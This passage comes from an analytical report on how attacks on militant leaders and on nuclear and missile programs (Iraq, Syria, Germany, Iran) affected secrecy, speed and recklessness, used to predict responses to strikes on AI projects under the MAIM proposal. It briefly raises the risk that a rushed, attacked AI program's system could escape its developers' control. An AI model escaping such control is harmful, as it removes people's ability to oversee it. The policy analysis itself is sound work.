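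The evidence that groups attack in revenge after a leader's death is mixed. Rigterink could not separate revenge from signaling, in which a group attacks to prove that it is still strong. Either motive should lead to more attacks that the group openly claims and more attacks on military targets, and Rigterink found both increases. But the increase in total attacks became significant only in the second month, and attacks on Americans did not rise. Neither motive explains why groups also made more attacks that they did not claim.

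Anger over civilian deaths did not clearly lead to more violence either. Rigterink found no increase in attacks after strikes that killed only civilians. According to Butt's (2019) review of Aqil Shah's *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?*, Shah relied mainly on interviews in Pakistan and found no evidence that the strikes significantly increased militant recruitment.

A desire for revenge would affect an AI program's safety only if leaders used the program to take revenge. They might demand a system for cyberattacks within months and order the staff to skip tests that took longer. They could instead retaliate with existing weapons while the researchers worked as carefully as before. Losing a data center could provoke either response, though deaths would probably make both more likely. Hatred would also increase enmity, which lowers the winner's safety in the model in *Racing to the Precipice*.

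Secrecy is the mechanism most likely to carry over to an AI program. Militant leaders in Pakistan stopped using communication devices, gave up meetings and lost touch with their followers for months at a time. Militants also punished locals they suspected of helping the Americans find targets, which *Does Insurgent Selective Punishment Deter Collaboration?* calls a counterespionage campaign. Survivors had reason to hide after any strike, whether or not it killed their leader.

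An AI program would respond similarly if it had something to hide and believed openness had helped the attacker. Most developers now publish some test results, let outsiders use their models and employ foreign researchers. If the government ended these practices after an attack, outsiders could no longer check the program's work.

Secrecy could also affect safety inside the program, depending on how the government imposed it. Militant leaders lost control because hiding meant cutting contact with their followers, while an AI program could keep its safety staff informed through secure channels. But if officials suspected that an insider had helped the attacker, they might let each team see only its own work. Safety staff could then miss a fault that appeared only when the teams combined their work, and engineers who noticed one might keep quiet for fear of seeming disloyal. The program could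 prevent this by giving safety staff access to everything, but a government looking for a saboteur would want fewer people to have that access.

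## Weapons programs that were attacked: Iraq, Syria and the wider record

Nuclear and missile programs resemble AI projects more than militant groups or cartels do. Governments fund them, they depend on scientists and specialized equipment, and rivals attack them to prevent a danger that is still years away. Some also resumed after an attack, so historians can compare the successor program with the original. Iraq is the best-documented case. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iraq spent the next decade secretly trying to build a bomb.

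### Iraq before the raid

France sold Iraq the reactor, called Osiraq or Osirak, in the mid-1970s. Iraq had wanted a different model that would have made enough plutonium, one of the two usual bomb materials, for five to eight warheads a year. France supplied a research reactor that would have made far less. In 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase a first step toward an Arab atomic weapon. Israeli agents damaged the reactor's cores in France in 1979 and may have murdered three engineers who worked for Iraq, but the project went ahead. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it began operating.

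Whether the raid removed a serious threat depends partly on how much plutonium the reactor could have made. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) collects estimates of this amount. The most advanced bomb designs need about 5 kilograms of plutonium, and a first Iraqi bomb would probably have needed more.

| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
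|---|---|---|
| CIA (1983) | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists (1979) | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |

The US Congressional Research Service was more doubtful still, estimating that a single warhead would most likely take 10 to 30 years. These figures describe what the reactor could do if nobody intervened, and Reiter thinks somebody would have. French technicians worked at the site and filed daily reports, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited regularly. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used extra fuel, and France, the only supplier, could have stopped deliveries.

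Some experts doubted that inspections would have worked. Iraq had kept IAEA inspectors out for several months after an Iranian air raid in 1980, saying the site was unsafe. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

Iraq's weapons effort was in poor shape before the raid. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and concluded that Iraq had no covert nuclear weapons program at that point. She described the Iraqi effort as "both directionless and disorganized", as quoted by Bennett Ramberg in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. Its leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, was in prison. Reiter reports, however, that in December 1979 Saddam had ordered the scientists to build a weapon. Both accounts can be right if Saddam wanted a bomb but had not yet given anyone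 the staff, money or organization to make one.

### What Iraq built afterward

Saddam freed Jafar in September 1981 and put him to work on a bomb. According to Jafar's memoir, Saddam said that Iraq could not hold off Israel without "something to deter them with". Reiter writes that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

The direction of the change is better established than its size. Reiter took the figures from Jafar and from Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi nuclear scientist, and notes that Hamza's reliability is disputed. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who once wrote an article with Hamza, came to believe Hamza was exaggerating. Reiter also doesn't say whether the sums are annual budgets or totals. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a smaller increase, a tenfold rise in scientists and money at Iraq's main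 nuclear site.

The program also disappeared from view. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which IAEA inspectors check that members are not building weapons. It let the inspectors confirm that the reactor was in ruins. Jafar had argued that leaving the treaty would reveal Iraq's intentions and that it was better to stay and learn how to deceive the inspectors. Meanwhile the scientists turned to enriched uranium, the other usual bomb material, at undeclared sites. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught them to disguise and disperse the buildings.

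This is the clearest evidence that an attack can make a program more reckless in one respect, by making it less visible to outsiders. Before the raid, foreigners worked inside Iraq's most important nuclear facility. Afterward they saw the wreckage of the old program but nothing of the new one. Braut-Hegghammer warns in the International Security policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that a strike can give the outside world a false sense of security. A government that had bombed a data center could make the same mistake if it took the lack of activity at the ruined site as proof of success.

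Reiter considers the objection that Iraq would have moved its program into secrecy anyway once inspectors had frustrated its plans for the reactor, and answers that the raid probably made this happen sooner. If so, outsiders lost sight of the program some years earlier than they otherwise would have, though they might have lost sight of it eventually without the raid.

It is harder to say whether the hidden program took more risks. Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer studied how close Iraq came to a bomb, not how safely its scientists handled dangerous material. The closest evidence comes from 1990. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August and war with an American-led coalition became likely, the government ordered a crash program to make one bomb quickly, partly from reactor fuel that France had supplied and the IAEA was monitoring. Using that fuel would have broken the arrangement that had kept the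 weapons effort hidden, and the scientists had not yet solved several basic design and production problems. But Iraq took these risks because it faced a new war, and the 1981 raid was at most an indirect cause.

Haste could do more damage in an AI program that had been attacked than in Iraq's nuclear program, because an AI system might escape its developers' control while they were still working on it. Iraq's bomb was a danger mainly if Iraq finished it.

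### Whether the raid bought time

Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense of the raid Reiter calls the best argued to date, points out that Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War began in January 1991. He argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, where it met supply, scientific and engineering problems that it never solved. He adds that hiding the work at several sites made it harder to coordinate.

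Reiter disputes the comparison behind this. Tamsett assumes that the reactor could have made 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times the Israeli estimate, and that nobody would have stopped it. If France would have cut off the fuel, the raid deprived Iraq of very little plutonium. Reiter also thinks Iraq would have had no bomb by 1991 even without the raid, because its scientists still had to design the other parts of a weapon and make it small enough to deliver.

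Braut-Hegghammer's conclusion is between these positions but closer to Reiter's. The raid made Iraq's route to a bomb harder and slower, but it also gave Iraq a determined program that was on the verge of success by 1991. Carpenter and Grufman, summarizing the article, quote its judgment that the raid's most important consequence was the "transformation and intensification" of Iraq's efforts.

Secrecy made Iraq's program slower as well as harder to watch. According to War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, the program began to make some progress only after an internal restructuring in the late 1980s, when the official in charge ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment from Germany and other countries. An AI program that went into hiding would probably lose some speed in the same way.

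By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected the centrifuges to be ready in 1993 or 1994, with enough material for a first bomb. Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and, by 1997, enough for three more each year. Both forecasts leave out the Gulf War. A state that attacks a drifting program could thus face a better organized one 12 to 14 years later.

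Supporters of the raid can answer that Iraq never finished the later program. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, argues that the raid delayed Iraq just long enough for other events to stop it for good. But the event that mattered was Saddam's invasion of Kuwait, which Israel could not have counted on in 1981. As in the models of racing firms, the danger returns if nobody changes the situation during the delay. Without the invasion, the danger from Iraq would have returned larger than before.

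### How inspectors ended the program

American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites during the 1991 war. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* recounts that many bombs missed, and that some sites escaped because the United States did not know that they existed or where they were. Iraq had concealed the program after the first attack, and this protected it in 1991.

After Iraq's defeat, international inspectors destroyed much of what the bombing had missed and stopped Iraq from rebuilding, while sanctions limited what it could buy. The US still used force when Iraq did not fully cooperate with the inspectors. In January 1993 its navy fired missiles at a uranium enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah that the bombing had left largely intact. Ramberg concludes in the Arms Control Association article that air power alone will not stop a country determined to get nuclear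 weapons, and that someone has to finish the work on the ground.

The 1981 and 1991 attacks on Iraq suggest that what follows an attack matters more than how much it destroys. Iraq's nuclear program grew after Israel's 1981 strike, which hit its target almost perfectly, but ended after the coalition's 1991 bombing, which left large parts of it standing. Inspections followed the 1991 bombing, but Iraq had also lost a major war and much of its army, and it accepted inspectors because it had little choice. No attacker could force inspections on China or the United States without a far larger war, so inspections of their AI projects would have to come from an agreement.

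Inspecting AI would also be harder in one way, because inspectors could not be sure of finding every copy of a model's weights.

### Why Syria did not rebuild

In September 2007 Israel bombed another reactor, at al-Kibar in Syria. North Korea was helping Syria build it, and it was not yet operating. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more about the plant. It did not rebuild the reactor, and no successor program on the scale of Iraq's is known.

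Ramberg attributes the difference to scientific capacity, arguing that force can end a country's nuclear ambitions if the country cannot rebuild. Iraq already had hundreds of nuclear scientists, including Jafar, and the raid killed very few people. Syria depended on North Korea for the reactor. Once Israel had exposed the project, North Korea had good reason to stay away, and any other supplier would have known that Syria was under suspicion. Braut-Hegghammer's brief similarly argues that countries with little nuclear infrastructure may find the cost of replacing it unacceptable and struggle to find suppliers of sensitive technology.

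Money probably mattered as well, since Syria had much less oil revenue than Iraq. The civil war that began in 2011 made a new reactor even less likely, but it cannot explain why the government did not rebuild in the four years between the strike and the war, when it was firmly in control.

The raid on Syria also exposed a hidden facility, whereas the attack on Iraq had made its program less visible by destroying a facility that foreigners could see. According to Global Security Review, Syria had never declared the site, and the raid led to IAEA inspections there and closer international attention to Syria's nuclear activities.

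The countries with the leading AI projects look much more like Iraq than Syria, and they have far greater resources than either. A smaller country might resemble Syria if a foreign company designed its data centers, supplied the chips and ran the systems. Destroying that project could end the country's AI ambitions if the supplier did not return. But such a country is less likely to be the first to build superintelligence, so an attack on it would remove less of the danger.

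### Rockets under a mountain

Germany's rocket program went underground much faster than Iraq's nuclear program did. On the night of August 17, 1943, nearly 600 British bombers attacked Peenemünde, the research center on the Baltic coast where German engineers were developing the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. The raid killed more than 700 people, most of them foreign laborers in a nearby camp. The dead included one of the program's leading engineers. Estimates of how long the raid delayed the rocket range from a few weeks to about two months.

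The German government moved V-2 production into former fuel depot tunnels in the Harz Mountains. Prisoners from the Buchenwald concentration camp arrived within days to enlarge the tunnels, and many slept underground next to the blasting. The factory delivered its first rockets in about four and a half months. About 60,000 prisoners passed through the Mittelbau-Dora camp there and its satellites, and about 20,000 died. The rockets killed several thousand people, mostly in London and Antwerp, so more people probably died producing the V-2 than in attacks with it.

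The raid sped up the rocket program's move underground and strengthened the SS, the Nazi organization that ran the concentration camps and wanted control of the rockets. Losing a vulnerable site gave the SS an argument for taking over. But the program's managers had already arranged to use camp prisoners as forced labor before August 1943, and heavier Allied bombing was pushing other German industries underground at the same time.

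The German case supports the prediction that an attacked AI project would pass to military or intelligence agencies, though Germany was a dictatorship already at war. Germany also avoided the delay of building bunkers by using existing tunnels, which is some evidence against the prediction that bunkers take too long to build to be an early response to an attack. This would be harder for a frontier data center, which needs far more power and cooling than a rocket factory, but a government could use existing underground sites for smaller parts of the work.

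### Sixteen attacks on nuclear programs

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) collected every instance between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They found that states were more likely to consider or carry out attacks when they had already fought the other country, when its government was highly authoritarian and when its foreign policy interests differed from their own. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to hold them back.

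Governments have also considered attacks on nuclear programs without carrying them out. American officials under President Kennedy considered bombing Chinese nuclear plants or sending in Taiwanese saboteurs. Indira Gandhi approved plans to attack Pakistan's enrichment plant but called off the raid at the last minute. The United States considered striking North Korea in 1994 but instead made a deal that lasted some years.

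The later study, *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011), examines the effects of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's program only modestly. Wartime attacks achieved less, because attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. In November 1943, for example, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a plant in occupied Norway that supplied Germany's nuclear research, but set back production by only a few months. Germany then tried to ship the remaining material home, and saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

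Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb. At that stage international law gives an attacker the least justification, so other states are most likely to condemn it. Attacks on chip production present a similar problem, since they gain the most time when carried out years before there is much evidence of danger.

Braut-Hegghammer's brief adds that a program's stage affects both how long an attack delays it and what the target does next.

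| Stage of the program when attacked | Likely response, according to Braut-Hegghammer |
|---|---|
| Little infrastructure | May give up, because rebuilding costs too much |
| Moving toward full capability | Mixed: higher costs, but more reason to want a deterrent |
| Able to make its own bomb material | May speed up, since it can rebuild quickly and officials have much invested |

Braut-Hegghammer offers this as a plausible hypothesis. It rests on very few cases, and the policy brief's main example of the last stage was Iran, whose enrichment plants had not yet suffered a major air strike. If the hypothesis holds for AI, the United States and China belong in the bottom row. They have the researchers, the companies and much of the industry needed to rebuild, and many people whose careers depend on it.

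The number of cases depends on the definition. Braut-Hegghammer counts only three discriminate attacks on nuclear infrastructure up to 2011: Norway, Iraq in 1981 and Syria. Horschig (2024), in *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye*, covers 1942 to 2023 and includes assassinations, which are the most common method, followed by airstrikes and sabotage. Horschig finds that such operations have become more frequent over time. Many of the additional cases were attacks on the same few countries, so they provide little independent evidence of how governments respond.

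The kind of selection effect that distorts studies of killed leaders also makes attacks on nuclear programs look more effective in a simple comparison. Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria all had their programs attacked, and none had a bomb by 2007, when the data for *Attacking the Atom* end. China, Pakistan and North Korea, whose rivals considered attacking them but held back, all built one. But Fuhrmann notes that Iraq and Syria each had one crucial site and were not on the verge of a bomb, which made them easy to attack and also easier to stop. The United States left China and North Korea alone partly because it thought the consequences of an attack would be too severe.

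The record includes almost no attacks on nuclear powers. The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1969, when China already had the bomb, but did not. Iraq fired missiles toward Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 and missed. The two countries with the most advanced AI projects both have nuclear weapons, so none of the 16 attacks shows how either would respond to losing an AI project.

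A program's recovery is also much easier to measure than its recklessness. Researchers can count its scientists and centrifuges, track its budget and estimate how many years it lost, but to judge how careful it was they would need to know which warnings its managers ignored. Even the basic facts about Iraq's program became available only because Iraq lost two wars, after which outsiders could inspect the program, read captured archives and interview its scientists. If Iraq had kept the program hidden, historians might still describe the 1981 raid as the end of its nuclear ambitions.

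## Iran's nuclear program under repeated attack

After Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's nuclear program, ten years passed before the next large attack. Iran's program has been through a cyberattack, several explosions, the killing of its scientists and two bombing campaigns in less than twenty years. For most of that time, IAEA inspectors counted its centrifuges and weighed its uranium about every three months, so they have measurements from before and after most of the attacks.

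In September 2025, three months after Israeli and American aircraft first bombed Iran's nuclear sites, Hendrycks and Khoja called MAIM "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They meant that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, works by stopping a project early, not by retaliation. Iran's conduct before and since is therefore a reasonable test of the proposal.

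Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to 3 to 5 percent for most power reactors and about 90 percent for weapons. Most of the enrichment work is done at low concentrations, so uranium at 60 percent has already had nearly all the work needed to reach weapons grade.

| Date | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
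| 2009–10 | Stuxnet cyberattack | 4,920 centrifuges enriching (May 2009) | 3,772 (January 2010), then 5,184 (February 2011) |
| 2010–12 | Killing of four scientists | About 8,600 centrifuges installed | About 19,000 (late 2013) |
| July 2020 | Explosion at a centrifuge assembly hall | Hall above ground | Work on a new hall inside a mountain |
| November 2020 | Killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Enrichment to 4.5 percent, wide inspections | 20 percent in January 2021, narrower inspections in February |
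| April 2021 | Sabotage at Natanz | Enrichment to 20 percent | 60 percent within a week |
| June 2025 | Israeli and American bombing | About 22,000 centrifuges at three sites | No known enrichment there, and no inspectors |
| From February 2026 | Second bombing campaign, killing of Ali Khamenei | A leader on record against a weapon | A leader who has not stated a view |

The last column lists what happened next, which may have had causes other than the attacks. In 2018, for example, the United States left the agreement that limited Iran's program, and sanctions and negotiations also affected Iran's decisions in the following years.

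### Stuxnet and the centrifuge count

Stuxnet was a computer worm that infected control equipment at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, and made centrifuges run at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it. Around the end of 2009 Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than ordinary breakdowns would easily explain.

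The IAEA's reports show that the number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell by 23 percent between May 2009 and January 2010. Output at Natanz still rose, from about 85 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas a month in mid-2009 to about 120 kilograms a month in early 2010, because the remaining machines were working better.

Jon Lindsay, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), accepts that the worm disrupted enrichment but thinks the disruption was brief. The attackers wanted to stay hidden, which limited how much they could break. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), finds the evidence of damage circumstantial and stresses that Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the supposed attack. Barzashka adds that the worm's discovery made Iran more careful about protecting its plants, so the attack may have helped the program in the long run.

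They disagree partly about how much Iran would have produced without the worm. If the 1,150 or so missing centrifuges had performed as well as the others did in early 2010, they would have added about 35 kilograms a month, or roughly 400 kilograms over the year or so before the numbers recovered. That is between three and four months of production. Even this may be too high. Iran had thousands of installed centrifuges that it was not using, so a shortage of machines may not have limited its output.

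Iran also began enriching to 20 percent in February 2010, around the time of the Stuxnet damage. It said it was making fuel for a research reactor in Tehran because talks on obtaining the fuel abroad had failed. Nobody had publicly identified the worm by then, and Iranian officials probably still thought their centrifuges were faulty, so Stuxnet is an unlikely reason for the decision despite the timing.

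### The killings, and the agreement that followed

Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four scientists and engineers connected to the program. Iran blamed Israel and the United States. A fifth target, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bomb in November 2010, and within three months the government put him in charge of Iran's atomic energy organization. The number of installed centrifuges more than doubled during his two and a half years in that job.

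Enrichment was already expanding before the killings, so the expansion is weak evidence that they provoked anything. The killings did not stop enrichment, which depended on thousands of trained people. They may have done more damage to research on weapon design, which needs rarer skills, but inspectors could not measure that.

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas, and give inspectors wider access. By January 2016 it had shipped out most of its enriched uranium and put about 13,000 centrifuges into monitored storage, some thirteen times as many as it had replaced after Stuxnet. Sanctions probably did more than sabotage to persuade Iran to negotiate, though sabotage may have helped. The agreement left the centrifuges intact, and many of its limits were due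 to expire.

The United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then began to break them one at a time, starting with the stockpile limit in mid-2019. By November 2020 it had about twelve times as much enriched uranium as the agreement allowed. Sabotage cannot explain the start of this growth, because the wave of explosions and killings at Iran's nuclear sites came later.

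### From 4.5 to 60 percent

An explosion in July 2020 wrecked a hall at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. Two months later, the head of its atomic energy organization announced a larger replacement in the mountains nearby. The tunnels at that site, which analysts call Pickaxe Mountain, are now among the places where Iran could rebuild. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, the tunnels could hold every stage from making centrifuge parts to enrichment. The institute is a Washington group led by the former inspector David Albright.

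Iran had responded similarly to the mere threat of attack. In 2009 it disclosed a second enrichment plant, dug into a mountain at Fordow, and told the IAEA that threats of military attack had led it to build there. MAIM would have states leave their AI projects exposed, but Iran did the opposite with its nuclear program twice, once under threat of attack and once after sabotage.

Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's past research on nuclear weapons, was killed in an ambush near Tehran on November 27, 2020. Four days later parliament passed a law that ordered enrichment to 20 percent, the installation of more advanced centrifuges and an end to the wider inspections unless other countries eased sanctions. Iran began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021. On February 23 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places, and since that month inspectors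 have not been inside the workshops that make centrifuge parts, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

Members of parliament had drafted the law before the killing, and President Hassan Rouhani's government opposed it as harmful to diplomacy. The killing probably gave hardliners the votes to pass it and made it awkward for the government to resist. The law was also a bargaining move. Joe Biden had just won the American presidency after promising to return to the agreement, and the law's deadline for easing sanctions fell shortly after his inauguration.

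Sabotage cut the power at Natanz on April 11, 2021, and damaged many centrifuges. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich to 60 percent for the first time, and it began that week. Rouhani presented the step as an answer to the attack. But indirect talks with the United States on reviving the agreement had begun in Vienna on April 6, and Iran, having just lost many of its centrifuges, had reason to show that it still had something to trade.

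The way Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent suggests that bargaining was a large part of its motive. It did the work at plants that inspectors could visit, and had made only a few kilograms by late May. A government seeking concessions needs the other side to know about such work, which a government set on building a bomb would want to hide. Before the bombing in 2025, the IAEA had verified 432.9 of Iran's 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent uranium.

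The total stock of enriched uranium is a poor measure of how the danger changed. Punja's *IAEA again highlights Iranian nuclear concerns* reports that it fell by about 800 kilograms in the summer of 2021, to 2,441 kilograms. It fell because Iran had fed uranium enriched to up to 2 percent back into its centrifuges to make uranium enriched to up to 5 percent, so Iran had less material but had already done more of the enrichment work.

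Sabotage also reduced what inspectors could see. In June 2021 an attack damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, and the IAEA's surveillance cameras there stopped working. According to Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, when the agency asked to service its equipment that September, Iran's representative said the site was still under security and judicial investigation. Officials who suspected that inspections had helped the saboteurs had a reason to refuse, but the refusal was also useful in negotiations.

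Inspectors also lost visibility for reasons unrelated to any attack on a nuclear site. Iran removed 27 cameras in June 2022 after the IAEA's board criticized it for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) notes that the agency admitted in May 2025, before any bombing, that it no longer had continuity of knowledge, meaning an unbroken record of where the material and equipment are. Inspectors who lose that record cannot restore it simply by returning.

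Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew fastest at the end of this period, from about 180 kilograms in October 2024 to about 440 in June 2025. The surge followed another critical vote by the IAEA's board in November 2024. Israel had also bombed military sites in Iran that October, which may have contributed. The collapse of the 2015 agreement still explains more of the growth since 2019 than sabotage does, but the attacks help explain when Iran took its largest steps and perhaps how large they were.

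### The bombing of June 2025

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations to cooperate with inspectors. The same day, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which the agency planned to inspect on June 13. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts that the bombing began that day and prevented the visit. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

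Israel attacked until June 24, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) lists seven damaged facilities that had contained nuclear material, including the three enrichment plants then operating, plus an unfinished reactor. Albright's institute estimated that nearly 22,000 centrifuges were out of action and that the bombed plants had "no identifiable route" left to weapons-grade uranium, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, adds that the strikes ruined the plants that prepare uranium for enrichment and damaged a centrifuge factory. But in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025), he says they also harmed the international inspection system.

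Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists in June 2025. Abbasi, who had survived the bomb in 2010, was one of them.

Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. It also accused the IAEA's director general of bias, as Alvira (2026) describes in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*. On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

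The IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on September 9 on how inspections could resume. Britain, France and Germany had started a process to restore UN sanctions because Iran had broken the 2015 agreement. President Masoud Pezeshkian said on September 26 that Iran would stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the government said it would suspend the Cairo agreement, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports. The sanctions took effect on September 28. On November 20 the IAEA's board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day.

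Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, blamed the whole breakdown on the American and Israeli attacks. This is partly right. The agency stopped inspecting on June 13 and then withdrew its staff because the bombing made the work unsafe. Without the war, inspectors would have gone to Isfahan that day. But by November Iran was also using access as leverage against sanctions and critical votes, as it had in 2022.

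### What inspectors can no longer see

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium when the bombing began, including the 440.9 kilograms at 60 percent. The 60 percent material would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, and the agency and Western powers believe most of it is intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

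In February 2026, the IAEA first stated where Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium, according to The Financial Express' *Iran stored highly enriched uranium at underground site, IAEA report says*. The uranium, enriched to 20 and 60 percent, had been in tunnels at Isfahan whose entrance the attackers had hit. Satellite images showed vehicles regularly going to the entrance, and the agency asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran replied that the tunnels had suffered "illegal military attacks" and did not let inspectors in. Late that month, inspectors also reported regular, unexplained activity at the bombed enrichment plants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026).

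Vehicles at an entrance could mean that Iran was removing the uranium, reinforcing the tunnel or clearing rubble. *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), says that Iran is not believed to have recovered its uranium, but that nobody knows whether the stocks survived. FDD is a Washington think tank that favors continued pressure on Iran, so its doubt about a recovery is not an attempt to play down the attacks.

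The second war began on February 28, 2026, two days after a round of indirect American–Iranian talks in Geneva. American and Israeli aircraft again hit some of the nuclear sites. The IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings of the large plant at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy water plant, and a damaged structure about 350 meters from the working reactor at Bushehr. It again stopped its inspections and resumed them only at Bushehr in June.

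Iran retaliated more widely this time. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5d* (2026) condemned Iran's attacks on several countries in the region in the first days of March. Drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf on the second day of the war. On May 17 another drone damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, forcing the plant to use its emergency generators. The IAEA (2026) reported the damage but did not name the attacker.

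In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum meant to end the war. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that under the memorandum Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive its sanctions without permanently ending them. Since then, the uranium has not left the country or come under inspection. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has repeated that Iran will not send the uranium abroad as part of any deal, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

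In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in twenty years. The European Union said in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) that no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning. Inspectors visited Bushehr again that month but no other facility, and in November the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports. At the board's meeting on November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

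The agency normally checks highly enriched uranium often enough to detect a diversion within a month. By early December 2026 it had not seen Iran's for almost eighteen months. It also cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has, because it lost access to the workshops in 2021. The estimate of 22,000 covers only machines at the bombed plants, not any in storage elsewhere.

### A new leader and the question of a bomb

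Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, died in the first attacks of the 2026 war. He had advanced the nuclear program for decades while publicly opposing nuclear weapons. Analysts described the aim as threshold status, meaning Iran could build a bomb quickly while avoiding the isolation that having one would bring. According to Al-Monitor (2026), Khamenei issued a fatwa, or religious ruling, against nuclear weapons in the early 2000s and repeated it in 2019, but never put it in writing.

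Khamenei's son Mojtaba took over in March. The Revolutionary Guards, the military force that had answered to Khamenei, became dominant. Reuters reported that month that demands for a weapon were growing louder and more public (*Iran hardliners ramp up calls for a nuclear bomb, sources say*, The Annapurna Express). Policy had not yet changed. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that Iran's position would not change much, but cautioned that the new leader had not spoken on the matter (*Does Iran's New Supreme Leader Share His Father's Rejection Of Nukes?*, StratNews Global).

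By July, American intelligence agencies thought that Mojtaba Khamenei was more interested in developing a nuclear weapon than Ali Khamenei had been. NDTV's *Mojtaba "More Interested" In Developing Nuclear Weapons Than His Father* adds that he had not publicly supported one. Much of the intelligence about his views is older, according to Israel National News' *US intelligence* (2026), so it may reflect what he thought before he became leader rather than what he has decided since.

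The public signals have since become stronger. On October 31 the leader's website published an order to meet any threat with a response that has "no geographical limit". Isfahani (2026), in the opinion piece *Iran’s ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*, reads this as the end of Ali Khamenei's 2,000-kilometer cap on missile range. In March, Iran had already fired two missiles toward the base on Diego Garcia, about 4,000 kilometers away, though it denied doing so. Isfahani concludes that Iran is racing toward a bomb.

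According to Goldberg's *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?* (2026), a senior general said in November that Islamic rulings on nuclear weapons could change. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear weapons* reports a similar shift among politicians and clerics.

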